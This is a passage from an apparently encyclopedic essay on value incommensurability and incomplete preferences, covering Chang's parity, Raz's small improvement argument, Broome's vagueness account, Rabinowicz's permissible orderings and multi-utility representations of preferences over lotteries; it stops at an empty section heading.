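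A utility function can represent such preferences. Suppose the friendship with Eve has a utility of 5 and the friendship with the butcher 1, while x million dollars has a utility of 5x/(x + 1). The first million is worth 2.5, nine million is worth 4.5, and no sum reaches 5. Someone with these utilities would give up the butcher's friendship for a million dollars but wouldn't give up Eve's for any amount. If the utilities add, she would also take a job that paid nine million dollars and carried a one-in-ten risk of losing Eve, since 0.9 × 5 + 4.5 = 9 is more than the 5 she has now. She would refuse to sell the friendship but would risk it for a career, as people seem to do. If she were friendless and had nine million dollars, she would pay it all for a friend like Eve. Chang's and Raz's accounts make different predictions about this last case.

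### Comparing in private

People may also routinely weigh companionship against money but avoid saying so. In *Strategic Basis of Principled Behavior*, the legal scholar Posner (1998) criticizes the idea that values are incommensurable and looks for strategic reasons behind principled conduct. A wife who hesitated over the offer of money for a month apart would give her husband reason to doubt her, so it is in her interest to refuse at once and look offended, even if a larger sum would tempt her. This would also explain why offers of cash offend people more than offers of jobs do. Someone may move abroad for many reasons, so the move reveals little about how much she values her friends, whereas taking the billionaire's cheque shows that she preferred the money to their company.

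If this were the whole explanation, people should be less indignant when nobody could ever find out about the offer. Many would surely be appalled by a secret offer too, though their reaction may be a habit formed by long practice. Experiments on refused trade-offs can help separate habit from conviction, but they can't show whether the conviction is correct.

The strategic explanation must also explain why the husband would be hurt. Chang makes a similar point about Eve, whose feelings might give a friend reason to be tactful but show that comparing is wrong only if Eve is right to be hurt. Perhaps the husband takes hesitation as a sign that his wife has a price someone could meet. Her prompt refusal then shows him that she ranks him far above the money, which fits Chang's account better than Raz's. Or perhaps he thinks a loving wife would not weigh him against money at all. In that case,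 a wife who only pretends to be shocked is imitating an attitude he believes some people really have.

Concealment is a less plausible explanation of Anderson's own example. A daughter who must lose a friend to save her mother has nobody to impress and no bargain to protect, yet she would still naturally ask what she owes each of them.

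## Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

A small bonus can reveal whether a person is indifferent between two options or has a gap in her preferences. Suppose she likes free coffee and has no preference between visiting a museum and going for a walk. If she is indifferent, adding a free coffee to the museum visit should make her prefer it. If she still prefers neither, she was not indifferent. Philosophers use a similar test to argue that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

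### The small improvement argument

Raz imagines a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. In Chang's version of the example, the clarinettist's salary then goes up by ten dollars, and the argument runs as follows:

1. The clarinet career is neither better nor worse than the law career.
2. The clarinet career with ten dollars more is better than the clarinet career without it.
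3. The improved clarinet career is not better than the law career.
4. Therefore, the original clarinet career is not better than, worse than or equally as good as the law career.

The first premise excludes "better" and "worse", so the argument only has to exclude "equally good". In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) show that this takes two applications of transitivity. Suppose the original clarinet career and the law career are equally good. The improved clarinet career is at least as good as the original one, which is at least as good as the law career, so by transitivity the improved clarinet career is at least as good as the law career. By premise 3 it is not better, so the law career must also be at least as good as the improved clarinet career. Since the original clarinet career is at least as good as the law career, it is also, by transitivity, at least as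 good as the improved clarinet career, which contradicts premise 2.

Someone who rejects transitivity, as Temkin does for some comparisons, can therefore accept all three premises and still call the careers equally good. Anyone else must deny a premise or accept the conclusion.

The argument was first about preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a hint of it in Leonard Savage's 1954 work and a version in a 1958 article by R. Duncan Luce, who credited it to Howard Raiffa. Savage wanted only a behavioural test to tell preference from indifference. In 1974 Ronald de Sousa turned the argument against the completeness axiom, and in the 1980s Raz, Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to value. If someone's preferences fit the pattern, they are incomplete, but the person may be irrational. The version about value, if it succeeds, would show that this incompleteness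 is not irrational, but its premises are easier to dispute.

In Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017), every comparison has a "covering consideration", the respect in which one thing is better than another. Law may be better than music with respect to income, worse with respect to artistic fulfilment, and neither better nor worse as a career. All three premises must use the same covering consideration. Ten extra dollars make the clarinet career better as a career but not more artistically fulfilling, so premise 2 would be false if fulfilment were the covering consideration. Some considerations don't apply to the things compared. The number four, for example, is neither tastier nor less tasty than the colour blue, but nobody has to choose between them by taste.

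### Incomparability

Raz concludes that the two careers are incomparable, but his argument rules out only that one is better or that they are equally good. To reach incomparability, he also needs what Chang calls the trichotomy thesis, that two things are comparable only if one is better or they are equally good.

The difference between law and music is not enough by itself to make them incomparable, because people easily compare very different things when one of them is bad enough. Chang compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equally creative. Yet a hopeless sculptor is plainly less creative than Mozart, even though sculpture and music are just as different in this case. So if Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable, the difference between their arts cannot be the whole reason.

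### Parity and the chaining argument

To argue that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, Chang imagines a line of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before in a single respect. The last is clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang then relies on the principle that when two things are very different in value, "a small unidimensional difference cannot trigger incomparability where before there was comparability". The second-last sculptor differs from the last only slightly and in one respect, so he is comparable with Mozart too. The same step can be repeated up the line to Michelangelo. Since the small improvement argument has already excluded the usual three relations, Chang concludes that a fourth holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, and calls it parity.

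The chaining argument resembles a well-known paradox. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but if that were always true, a man could lose all his hair without becoming bald. Luke Elson and others have objected that the chaining argument may fail in the same way, because a principle that looks safe for each step can fail over many steps.

Another charge is that the principle begs the question. Going up the line, we eventually reach a sculptor who is no longer less creative than Mozart, but is neither more nor equally creative. Someone who accepts the trichotomy thesis thinks that comparability ends exactly there, however small the step. Carlson (2007) writes in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness* that a committed trichotomist will refuse this step, though he thinks the later ones are less problematic. The principle therefore gives a trichotomist little reason to change his mind.

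Carlson tries to make parity less mysterious by defining it using only "better than". Suppose one sculptor in the line is not worse than Mozart, but everyone worse than this sculptor is also worse than Mozart. Carlson then calls Mozart "almost better" than the sculptor. Michelangelo is better than the same sculptor, and Carlson therefore counts Mozart and Michelangelo as on a par, provided that neither is better than the other. In general, two things are on a par if neither is better and some third thing is worse than one of them and almost worse than the other, or better than one and almost better than the other.

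Carlson doesn't argue that such cases exist. But if his definition is right, Raz and Chang could agree on every fact about what is better than what and still disagree about whether Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. They would then be disagreeing about which patterns of betterness count as comparability.

Chang has also described parity directly, as a difference in value that has a size but no direction. She compares it to the distance between London and Glasgow, which is 345 air miles in no particular direction. Carlson objects that distance belongs to a pair of places, whereas goodness belongs to each thing separately. If one thing has five units of value and another has three, the difference of two has no direction only because we have ignored which thing has more. Chang could say that the difference is in quality rather than quantity. Carlson replies that if things can be better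 or worse than each other only when they share a quality of value, things that differ in quality look incomparable.

Parfit similarly thought that options may be only imprecisely comparable. He imagined a novelist and two poets competing for a literary prize. Neither the novelist nor the first poet is worse than the other. The second poet is slightly better than the first, but still not better than the novelist. Parfit thought the comparison would stay imprecise even if we knew all the facts. Chang argues in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2016) that "imprecisely equal" is just another name for parity, not a kind of equality.

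### Vagueness

John Broome thinks that hard comparisons are hard because "better" is vague. Some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, because there are many acceptable places to draw the line. On a common theory of vagueness, a statement is definitely true if it is true wherever we could acceptably draw the line. A career in law may be better than one in music on some acceptable ways of making "better" precise and worse on others, in which case neither career is definitely better. On this view, people who accept the first premise of the small improvement argument have confused "neither career is definitely better" with "it is definite that neither career is better".

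Broome argued against any further kind of gap using what he called the collapsing principle: if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Suppose we compare one clarinet career with a range of law careers, from miserable to splendid. Suppose also that some law careers in the middle are definitely neither better nor worse than the clarinet career, nor equally good. The upper edge of that group would be vague, since no exact salary marks the point where law becomes better. The clarinet career is definitely not better than a law career on that edge, but it is unclear whether the law career is better. The principle implies that the law career is definitely better, so it is not on the edge. So there is no such group, only a range of law careers for which it is vague which career is better.

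In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, his chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Broome accepts that the collapsing principle has exceptions. He was convinced by an example from Elson, who prefers large countries for his holidays but otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better for him than France, but France may be better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which is true only if France is definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

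Broome replies that Elson's preference is contrived and that he knows of no more natural exceptions. Dorr and colleagues offer one about weight, in which a sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue and it is still unclear whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, but the statue may be heavier than the original bronze. Broome's principle then implies that the statue is definitely heavier. By the same reasoning, the statue is definitely lighter than the original bronze and the crown together. The statue would therefore include some but not all of the crown, which is absurd. Broome could object that the vague term here is "the statue", not "heavier", but his principle as stated makes no exception for such cases.

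Broome now puts more weight on an argument about gradation. If we slowly improve the law career, it seems to get closer to being better than the clarinet career. Vagueness explains this, because the law career is better on more and more of the acceptable ways of making "better" precise. If instead a range of law careers are all definitely neither better nor worse than the clarinet career, improving the law career within that range brings it no closer to being better. Broome admits that this evidence is inconclusive, since something other than vagueness might produce the gradation.

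In another chapter of the same book, Chang objects that we can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation, but not a hard choice. A woman who declares that "better career" will from now on apply to law has not learned what to do with her life. That is true, but a defender of vagueness can reply that she wanted to know which career was better in the ordinary sense of the word, and a new definition doesn't answer that question.

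### Ignorance

Perhaps one career is better, or the two are equally good, and we just can't tell. The value of a career depends on so many things, many of them in the future, that it would be surprising if people could always tell which was better. Someone who can't tell whether law is better still won't be able to tell if its pay rises by ten dollars.

Chang answers with a choice that people can judge with much more authority. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You judge that neither does. You add whipped cream to the pie, which definitely improves it, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. If the improvement is within your margin of error, Chang suggests adding another dollop and some cinnamon.

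This doesn't quite rule out ignorance, because the margin of error may be larger for some comparisons than others. A person might easily notice that cream improves a pie but be much worse at comparing pies with sorbets. Adding cream might then be too small an improvement for her to judge the pie better than the sorbet, though a larger improvement might be enough. Still, it is hard to believe that one dessert tastes better to her now if she can't tell which after tasting both. Ignorance is a more convincing explanation for careers than for desserts, so it probably doesn't explain every case.

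### Full comparability

Some philosophers argue that gaps in value are impossible. Donald Regan argues from the requirements of practical reason that any two things can be compared in how good they are, in G. E. Moore's sense of "good". Dorr and colleagues argue more generally, from the logic of comparative words such as "healthier" and "more beautiful", that if two things can each be assessed for some quality, then either one has more of it or they have it equally.

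Dorr and colleagues' evidence includes inferences that people make without hesitation, such as the inference that if Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's is better. If the two papers were incomparable, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. Dorr and colleagues call two things incomparable whenever neither is at least as good as the other, so their argument also applies to parity. The inference sounds just as safe with "funny" or "beautiful", where incomparability should be common because each word covers many different qualities.

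A second argument also starts from an inference that seems safe, that if Kara is healthy and Sam is not, then Kara is healthier than Sam. Suppose that a clarinet career paying $60,000 is good, but one paying ten dollars less is not. A law career then can't be incomparable with both. If it is good, it is better than the lower-paid clarinet career, and if it isn't, the higher-paid clarinet career is better than it. So gaps of the kind Raz describes would have to disappear at exactly the salary where clarinet careers become good, wherever that is, and again where they become very good, extremely good or among the best. It is hard to see why a ten-dollar rise should leave room for a gap everywhere except at these points.

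Carlson and Risberg (2025) reply to this second argument in *In defense of value incomparability*. One way to resist it is to say that a career is good if it is better than some benchmark, such as an ordinary office job. A law career that is neither better nor worse than the office job is then not good. A clarinet career slightly better than the office job is good, but it need not be better than the law career. On this account, anyone who believes in gaps has a reason to reject the inference about Kara and Sam as a general rule, but must then explain why it sounds valid. Dorr and colleagues think it is not enough to say that the inference usually works, because many inferences that usually work don't sound valid. For example, few foods are pecan pies, but nobody infers that something isn't a pecan pie because it is food.

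Dorr and colleagues explain the apparent gaps much as Broome does, as borderline cases of vague words, but without his collapsing principle. Their case from ordinary speech is strong evidence about what "better" means but weaker evidence about rational choice, because some relations that matter to choice may not be comparatives. They mention that logicians sometimes use "at least as strong as" to mean "entails", so that when neither of two statements entails the other, neither is at least as strong as the other. They don't count this as a genuine comparative. The relation that holds between two options when everyone ought to prefer the first might have similar gaps, even if "better" does not.

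### Permissible preferences

Joshua Gert and Wlodek Rabinowicz analyse value through such a relation. They build on the idea, which Anderson shares, that a thing is good if it is fitting to value it. On Rabinowicz's version, X is better than Y if rationality requires us to prefer X. X and Y are on a par if preferring X and preferring Y are both permissible. Law and music are on a par, for example, if one reasonable person may prefer law while another prefers music.

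We can represent this by listing the orderings that a reasonable person could have. Suppose there are only three, each running from best to worst:

- improved clarinet career, original clarinet career, law career
- improved clarinet career, law career, original clarinet career
- law career, improved clarinet career, original clarinet career

All three orderings rank the improved clarinet career above the original, so it is better. They differ on how law ranks against each clarinet career, so law is on a par with both. The premises of the small improvement argument are therefore all true, even though each ordering is complete and transitive.

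Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz use sets of permissible orderings to define degrees between "better" and "worse". In the example, law ranks above the original clarinet career in two of the three orderings, but above the improved one in only one. Law is therefore closer to being better than the original career than to being better than the improved one. This supplies the gradation that Broome wanted without treating "better" as vague, so his second argument doesn't favour vagueness over this view.

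Parity is only one possible relation between two options. A person can prefer X, prefer Y, be indifferent, or leave the two unranked. Each of these four attitudes is either permissible or not, and at least one must be, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible value relations. X and Y are incomparable, for instance, if the only permissible attitude is to leave them unranked. Rabinowicz regards the 15 as logical possibilities and allows that some may never occur.

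Dorr and colleagues object to one of the cases Rabinowicz allows, in which we may prefer X to Y or be indifferent between them, but may take no other attitude. Rabinowicz counts X as at least as good as Y, because one of those two attitudes is required. He does not count Y as at least as good as X, because we may prefer X. Yet he does not count X as better, because we may also be indifferent. In ordinary usage, if X is at least as good as Y but the reverse doesn't hold, then X is better. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this consequence. The problem is fairly minor, since it affects how he defines "at least as good as" and not his account of the two careers.

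Johan Gustafsson worries instead that Chang's chaining argument for a fourth value relation works equally well for preferences. If so, anyone who accepts the argument should also accept a fourth kind of preference. Rabinowicz can resist this conclusion because he doesn't need the chaining argument. He explains parity by disagreement between permissible orderings, each of which can consist of ordinary preferences and indifference.

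### Which views conflict with completeness

Completeness is an axiom about preferences, but most of these views are about value. They are relevant to the axiom only if a rational person's preferences must match the value of her options, so that she prefers whichever option is better and is indifferent only between equally good options.

If they must, Raz and Chang both contradict completeness, because neither career is at least as good as the other, whether the two are incomparable or on a par. Chang, whose doctoral thesis argued that no bearers of value are incomparable, could accept a weaker axiom that adds parity as a fourth possibility. But a single utility function could not represent the resulting ranking, just as it could not represent Ashraf's.

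The other explanations are compatible with the completeness axiom. If we are merely ignorant, there is a complete ranking that we don't know. If Broome is right, every acceptable way of making "better" precise gives a complete ranking, but nothing singles out one of them as correct, so completeness gives a person less guidance than it seems to. Dorr and colleagues apply their principle to verbs as well as adjectives. If it holds for "wants", then anyone who wants two things to some degree must want one more or want them equally. Completeness would then be true even of irrational people, so it would no longer be a requirement that anyone could fail to meet.

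Rabinowicz's analysis separates preferences from value. Law is neither better nor worse than music, nor equally good, but a person who firmly prefers law makes no mistake, and her preferences may be complete. A defender of the maximizing model can therefore accept that some options are neither better, worse nor equal in value and still ask each person to adopt one of the permissible complete orderings. The defender then has to explain why anyone must adopt one, since Rabinowicz allows that leaving two options unranked may also be permissible.

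## How a choice can be rational when no option is best

During the German occupation of France, a student asked the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre for advice. He wanted to go to England and join the Free French Forces, but his mother had already lost one son to the war and lived only for him. Whether he left or stayed, he would lose something that the course he chose could not replace. One course could still have been better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who takes two scoops of vanilla over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate even though she clearly prefers vanilla. But suppose the student has to choose even though, after thinking it over, he finds neither course better, and a slightly safer crossing to England would not settle the matter.

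Sartre told the student that he was free and had to choose. *Hard Choices* describes Sartre as holding that no reasons or values favoured either course before the student chose. The student also couldn't simply follow his stronger feeling, because Sartre thought that only staying with his mother could prove how much he loved her.

The student's choice was painful precisely because he had a strong reason for each course. Without such reasons, he might as well have spent the war playing cards. Raz, Chang and Anderson all accept that he had them, but they disagree about what can make his choice rational once those reasons have ruled out options like playing cards.

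### Eligible options and the will

In *Incommensurability and agency*, Raz (1999) contrasts two conceptions of human agency. On the rationalist conception, people typically do whatever they think is "supported by the strongest reason". On the classical conception, which Raz defends, reasons typically make several options eligible, and the person chooses one of them. An option is eligible if the person has no stronger reason to do something else.

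Times Higher Education's *Charity or char*, a review of Raz's work, gives the example of someone who gets a modest pay rise and could either give more to charity or hire a cleaner. Her reasons make both options eligible, and then she must simply decide. *Beyond Rationalism* notes that on Raz's view a person's reasons don't fully explain what she does. They explain why she gave the money to charity instead of burning it, but not why she chose charity over a cleaner.

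Raz starts from the ordinary belief that people usually have several reasonable options. If one option always had the strongest reasons behind it, only that option would be reasonable. Exact ties are rare, so Raz concludes that most of these options must be incomparable. Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, replies that the ordinary belief doesn't favour Raz's view, because someone who thinks the options are comparable can hold it too. For example, the options could be on a par.

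Raz denies that wanting something is a reason to have it, yet he also says that if a pear and a banana are incomparable and you want the banana, it would be irrational to take the pear. Chang finds this puzzling. If you want the banana because it is creamy, you already took its creaminess into account when you compared the fruits. If your wanting it is a new reason, you have more reason to take the banana, so the choice is no longer between incomparable options.

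Raz's best answer is that wanting, in this sense, is like intending. Once you have settled on the banana, it would be odd to reach for the pear without a reason to change your mind. That explains why you should follow through, but not why you settled on the banana. Raz can accept this, since he thinks your reasons did not favor either fruit over the other.

### Whether a choice needs a comparison

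Chang defends comparativism, the view that a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options with respect to what matters in the choice. That relation also determines which choice is justified. Comparativism doesn't require the student to make the comparison himself, and the relation need not come from weighing. One reason may silence another, for instance, instead of outweighing it. Chang matches each relation with a response:

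| How A and B are related | Appropriate response |
|---|---|
| A is better | Choose A |
| They are equally good | Pick either |
| They are on a par | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| They are incomparable | Plump for either |

The distinction between picking and choosing comes from a 1977 article by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. A shopper who takes one of two identical tins of soup is picking. She has a reason to take the tin, because she wants soup, but no reason to take it over the other. If the other tin were dented, she would have such a reason and would be choosing. Plumping, in Chang's sense, is selecting an option for no reason at all, and it falls outside rational agency.

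If the student's options were incomparable, then, he could only plump for one. Chang thinks this is a reason to doubt that hard choices are between incomparable options, because people seem to make hard choices for reasons. A student who stays at home, for example, does so because his mother needs him. It is also unclear what sort of act plumping would be, since it is neither a reflex, like grabbing a branch while falling down a cliff, nor an outburst, like throwing a computer across the room.

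This argument assumes comparativism. Raz can say that the student who stays acts for a good reason, even though it doesn't defeat his reason for going. Chang objects that Raz treats practical reason like the law, which permits people to brush their teeth only because the state has no interest in regulating it. She argues that practical reason governs everything people do intentionally, so it cannot permit an act by default. But the comparison with the law seems unfair, because the law gives people no reason to brush their teeth, whereas the student has a strong reason to stay. Chang and Raz disagree about whether that reason must also compare in some way with his reason for going, or whether it is enough that his reason for going doesn't defeat it.

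Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, argues that choices between incomparable options can be justified on grounds that comparativists can accept. Hsieh describes comparativism more broadly than Chang does, as the view that comparative facts about the options determine what a person rationally ought to choose. Such facts could arguably include that going to England is no worse than staying, or that both are better than playing cards. Chang would reply that to call one option "no worse" than another is only to say how they are not related.

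Hsieh also warns that adding a fourth relation such as parity would make "at least as good as" intransitive, which many would consider too serious a drawback. Suppose that options on a par are at least as good as each other, and that staying is on a par with both going by the original crossing and going by a safer one. Then going by the original crossing is at least as good as staying, and staying is at least as good as going by the safer crossing. By transitivity, the original crossing is at least as good as the safer one, which is false. Chang can avoid this result by denying that options on a par are at least as good as each other. *Hard Choices* gives up only the transitivity of "not worse than".

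Someone who thinks that "better" is vague need not take a side in this dispute. Elson argues in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* that if it is indeterminate which of two options is best, a person may take either. Whichever course the student takes, it is not definitely true that he ought to have taken the other.

### Creating a reason by committing

The student can know that two options are on a par and still not know which to take. *Hard Choices* therefore distinguishes given reasons from will-based reasons. Given reasons come from facts that don't depend on the student's will, such as his mother's loneliness, which is a reason to stay. He creates will-based reasons by committing to something. Chang holds that if he puts his will behind his mother's loneliness, it also becomes a will-based reason to stay, and he may then have most reason to stay. Another student could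 commit to the liberation of France and have most reason to go. In Chang's view, such commitments help make people the distinct rational agents they are.

Unlike a promise, this kind of commitment doesn't require another person to receive it. The student can commit himself without telling anyone, and he can also withdraw. Someone who commits to a life with George may back out the next moment, and the will-based reason then disappears. If the two have already married, a given reason to pay alimony may remain.

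A person does not have to commit. She may drift into law school because it will please her parents, without putting her will behind pleasing them. Chang thinks drifting is also rational, since it goes against no given reason.

Chang argues that committing involves willing a consideration to be a reason, which is more than believing, wanting or planning something. People who do this presuppose that they can succeed, much as someone who stipulates a meaning for a word presupposes that stipulation can give words meaning. Chang concludes that if such commitments change people's reasons, the will must be the source of the new ones. The presupposition doesn't show that commitments do change people's reasons, because people can presuppose that they can do something they can't.

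In an earlier argument, Chang observes that people keep deliberating about hard choices after concluding that their reasons have run out, and that this often seems rational. If they have nothing left to discover, perhaps they are creating reasons. Elson offers a simpler explanation: deliberation has benefits and drawbacks, like any other activity. Elson once found what seemed to be the best travel insurance, kept comparing policies anyway, and finally bought the original one with more confidence. It would be silly, though, to agonise over two bunches of bananas, one riper and the other bigger, even if neither is better and they are not equally good. How long it makes sense to deliberate seems to depend on what a person stands to gain from it, so Chang's observation gives little support to will-based reasons.

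### Whether willing can justify anything

On Chang's view, people can create reasons by committing themselves to an option, but only where given reasons have run out, so they cannot make just any choice rational by willing it. Elson compares given reasons to the fence around a playground, within which people may create reasons as they like. The student could commit himself to staying or to going, but not to informing for the Germans. Chang objects that Kantians who hold that the will is the only source of practical reasons have trouble explaining why nobody can will themselves a reason to commit murder.

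Chang's reply succeeds only if some given reasons hold whatever a person wants. Chang allows that some given reasons may depend on desires. If all of them did, they might not rule out murder for a man with sufficiently vicious desires. He could also change what they rule out by changing his desires. Elson, who explores the view that all reasons come from desires, describes a smoker who has most reason to quit but dwells on how horrible withdrawal will be. The smoker shouldn't do this, but if it changes his desires enough, he will then have most reason to go on smoking.

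Elson adds that the restriction does little to reassure people who doubt that anyone can create reasons just by willing them. If the student commits himself at noon to staying with his mother and withdraws the commitment at one o'clock, he hasn't violated it. He would violate it if he neglected her while still committed, so the commitment does constrain him, but only until he chooses to withdraw it.

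Raz's view permits the same choices without any new reasons. Chang's view adds an explanation of why, once the student has decided to stay, staying can seem to be what he has most reason to do. It may also explain why he should not keep changing his mind, which matters when choices come in sequence. A more modest explanation is that people come to want what they have chosen. Elson doubts that this always happens, and reports often selecting an option without coming to want it more than the others.

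### What the act expresses

On Anderson's theory, the student can ask which acts adequately express his love for his mother and his loyalty to his country. Like the woman whose mother and friend needed her at the same time, he may have more than one way to express both. He could go to England and ask a neighbour to look after his mother, or stay with her and help the Resistance when he can. But he could not justify leaving just to get away from her grief.

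Sartre's remark about feelings raises an objection to this method. If the student's love becomes real only when he acts on it, he can't consult it to decide how to act. Anderson and Pildes themselves hold that expressing an attitude helps to make it real. But the student has presumably been acting out of love for his mother for years, so he doesn't have to wait for this decision to find out whether he loves her.

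If both courses of action are adequate, Anderson's theory leaves the decision to the student, much as Raz's does. But the attitudes that permit both courses may still limit how he decides between them. A whim may be enough to decide how to spend a free Sunday, but leaving his mother on a whim would insult her.

### Tossing a coin

The maximizing model permits a person to choose between tied options by tossing a coin. Sartre would presumably say that the student could not escape his choice this way, because he would still have to choose whether to follow the result.

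*Hard Choices* treats a coin toss as a suitable way to choose between equally good options, but not between careers that are on a par. It is hard to see why, if drifting into a career is rational. A graduate who chooses law school by tossing a coin acts against her given reasons no more than one who goes there because it is easiest. Chang can say that both waste an opportunity to commit themselves, but that doesn't make the toss irrational.

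On Raz's view, the student may toss a coin because both courses are eligible. But if the coin comes down for England and he then realizes that he wants to stay, Raz's remarks about the banana suggest that he should ignore the result. Elson puts more weight on the stakes. Many people would roll a die to decide what to have for dinner, but few would choose a house to buy that way, because thinking longer about a house is more likely to be worth the time.

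Anderson's theory suggests that whether to toss a coin depends on what the toss would express. If the student tossed a coin to decide whether to leave his mother, he might show that he didn't take her seriously. But in the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard tells a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and says both will die if she refuses. She could toss a coin because she loves them equally and will not favour either.

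Chance may also have a place in decisions made for strangers, where an official can hardly justify a policy by saying she has committed herself to it. Boot imagines a health service that can treat only 500 of 1,000 patients with the same disease. Treatment would give each of the 500 sicker patients the equivalent of one year in full health. Each of the other 500 would gain two. Boot argues that when neither need nor benefit is definitely more important, officials cannot give a complete and impartial justification for choosing either group over the other.

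A lottery among all 1,000 patients would be impartial in one sense. On average it would treat 250 people from each group and yield 750 healthy years. But a patient's need and likely benefit would not affect whether she was treated, although both are reasons to treat her.

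## Representing incomplete preferences with several utility functions

Health officials who cannot rank two groups of patients still know that treating 500 people from either group is better than treating 400 from the same group. Decision theorists drop completeness and use several utility functions instead of one so that they can represent preferences like this without inventing a ranking of the groups. In a multi-utility representation, a person weakly prefers one option to another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as much utility. She cannot rank two options when the functions disagree about which is better.

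### Three careers

Suppose a graduate can become a clarinettist (A), a lawyer (B), or a contracts manager for an orchestra (C), which offers a little of what attracts her to each of the other two. She evaluates careers in two ways, u₁ and u₂, and is unwilling to give up either. u₁ puts most weight on making music, and u₂ on arguing cases.

| Career | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A: clarinettist | 10 | 0 |
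| B: lawyer | 0 | 10 |
| C: orchestra manager | 4 | 4 |

u₁ ranks A above C and C above B, while u₂ ranks them the other way round, so she has a gap between every two of the careers. All three are maximal, because she strictly prefers none of them to any other, but none is optimal.

If the clarinettist's salary rises by ten dollars, A gains 0.01 under both functions. She prefers the better-paid job to the original, since it scores 10.01 and 0.01 instead of 10 and 0. But u₂ still ranks law far above it, so the gap between music and law remains, as in the small improvement argument. The gap will close once music scores at least 10 under u₂, because she will then weakly prefer music to law.

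The functions apply to lotteries too. A coin toss between A and B has an expected utility of 5 under each function, so she prefers the toss to C, although she prefers neither A nor B to C.

### Aumann's single function

The mathematician Robert Aumann developed an early theory of this kind in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, because he doubted that rationality requires people to have definite preferences between all possible lotteries. He kept a single utility function but weakened its link to preference. Writing E(p) for the expected utility of lottery p, an Aumann utility satisfies two conditions:

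- If p ≻ q, then E(p) > E(q).
- If p ~ q, then E(p) = E(q).

The conditions let us infer how expected utilities compare from a person's preferences, but not the reverse. If p has a higher expected utility than q, the person may prefer p or may have a preference gap between the two.

The average of u₁ and u₂ is an Aumann utility for the graduate. It assigns 5 to both A and B, and 4 to C. But someone who was indifferent between A and B, and preferred both to C, could have the same function, so we cannot recover the graduate's preferences from it. Giving u₁ nine times the weight of u₂ yields another Aumann utility, which assigns 9 to A, 1 to B and 4 to C. Unlike the average, it ranks C above B.

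An Aumann utility still helps find something to choose, because any option that maximizes it is maximal. But maximizing it may not identify all the maximal options. If u₁ has weight w and u₂ has weight 1 − w, then A scores 10w and B scores 10(1 − w). The higher of these is always at least 5, while C always scores 4, so no weighting ranks C first.

### The multi-utility theorem

*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) uses a set of utility functions to recover all of a person's preferences. It traces the idea to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who remarked in 1944 that a theory without completeness would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility" but did not work it out.

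Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries that are transitive and on which every lottery is at least as good as itself. Such preferences satisfy independence and continuity if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q:

p ≿ q if and only if Eₚ(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

Here Eₚ(u) is the expected value of u under p. Continuity has to be defined differently here, because the earlier axiom required that, for any option between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as that option. An option that scores 3 on one function and 6 on the other lies between one that scores 10 on both and one that scores 0 on both, but no lottery over the other two options scores 3 and 6. Dubra and colleagues instead require weak preferences to hold in the limit. If p₁ ≿ q₁, p₂ ≿ q₂ and so on, and the two sequences of lotteries approach p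 and q, then p ≿ q.

Preferences with such a representation satisfy the axioms. Mixing p and q with the same third lottery shrinks the difference between their expected utilities by the same factor under every function, so it never reverses a comparison. If each lottery in one sequence has an expected utility at least as high as its counterpart in another, the same is true of the sequences' limits.

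The proof of the other direction is geometric. By independence, whether the graduate weakly prefers p to q depends only on how the probabilities shift from q to p. If she welcomes a shift of ten percentage points from C, split equally between A and B, she welcomes it however the other ninety are distributed. She also welcomes any larger or smaller version of a welcome shift, and any sum of welcome shifts, so these shifts form a cone. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Any such cone is the overlap of half-spaces, each containing exactly the shifts that don't lower the expected value of a particular function. Those functions make up U. If preferences are complete, one half-space is enough, so a single utility function represents them.

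The graduate's cone consists of the shifts she welcomes, which are those that move probability from C to both A and B, with neither gaining more than one and a half times as much as the other. She therefore prefers a lottery between A and B to C whenever the chance of A is between 40% and 60%.

Dubra and colleagues prove the theorem for a class of outcome sets that includes every finite set and every closed range of sums of money. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, shows that for lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes, the theorem holds if the full set of outcomes can be put in a list, even an infinite one, and can fail otherwise.

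*Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella 2019) shows that weaker representations exist even without transitivity and continuity. In Leonetti's version, a person has a family of sets of utility functions and weakly prefers p to q when every set contains at least one function that ranks p at least as high as q, much as a proposal might need a supporter on every committee in an organization.

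### What the preferences fix

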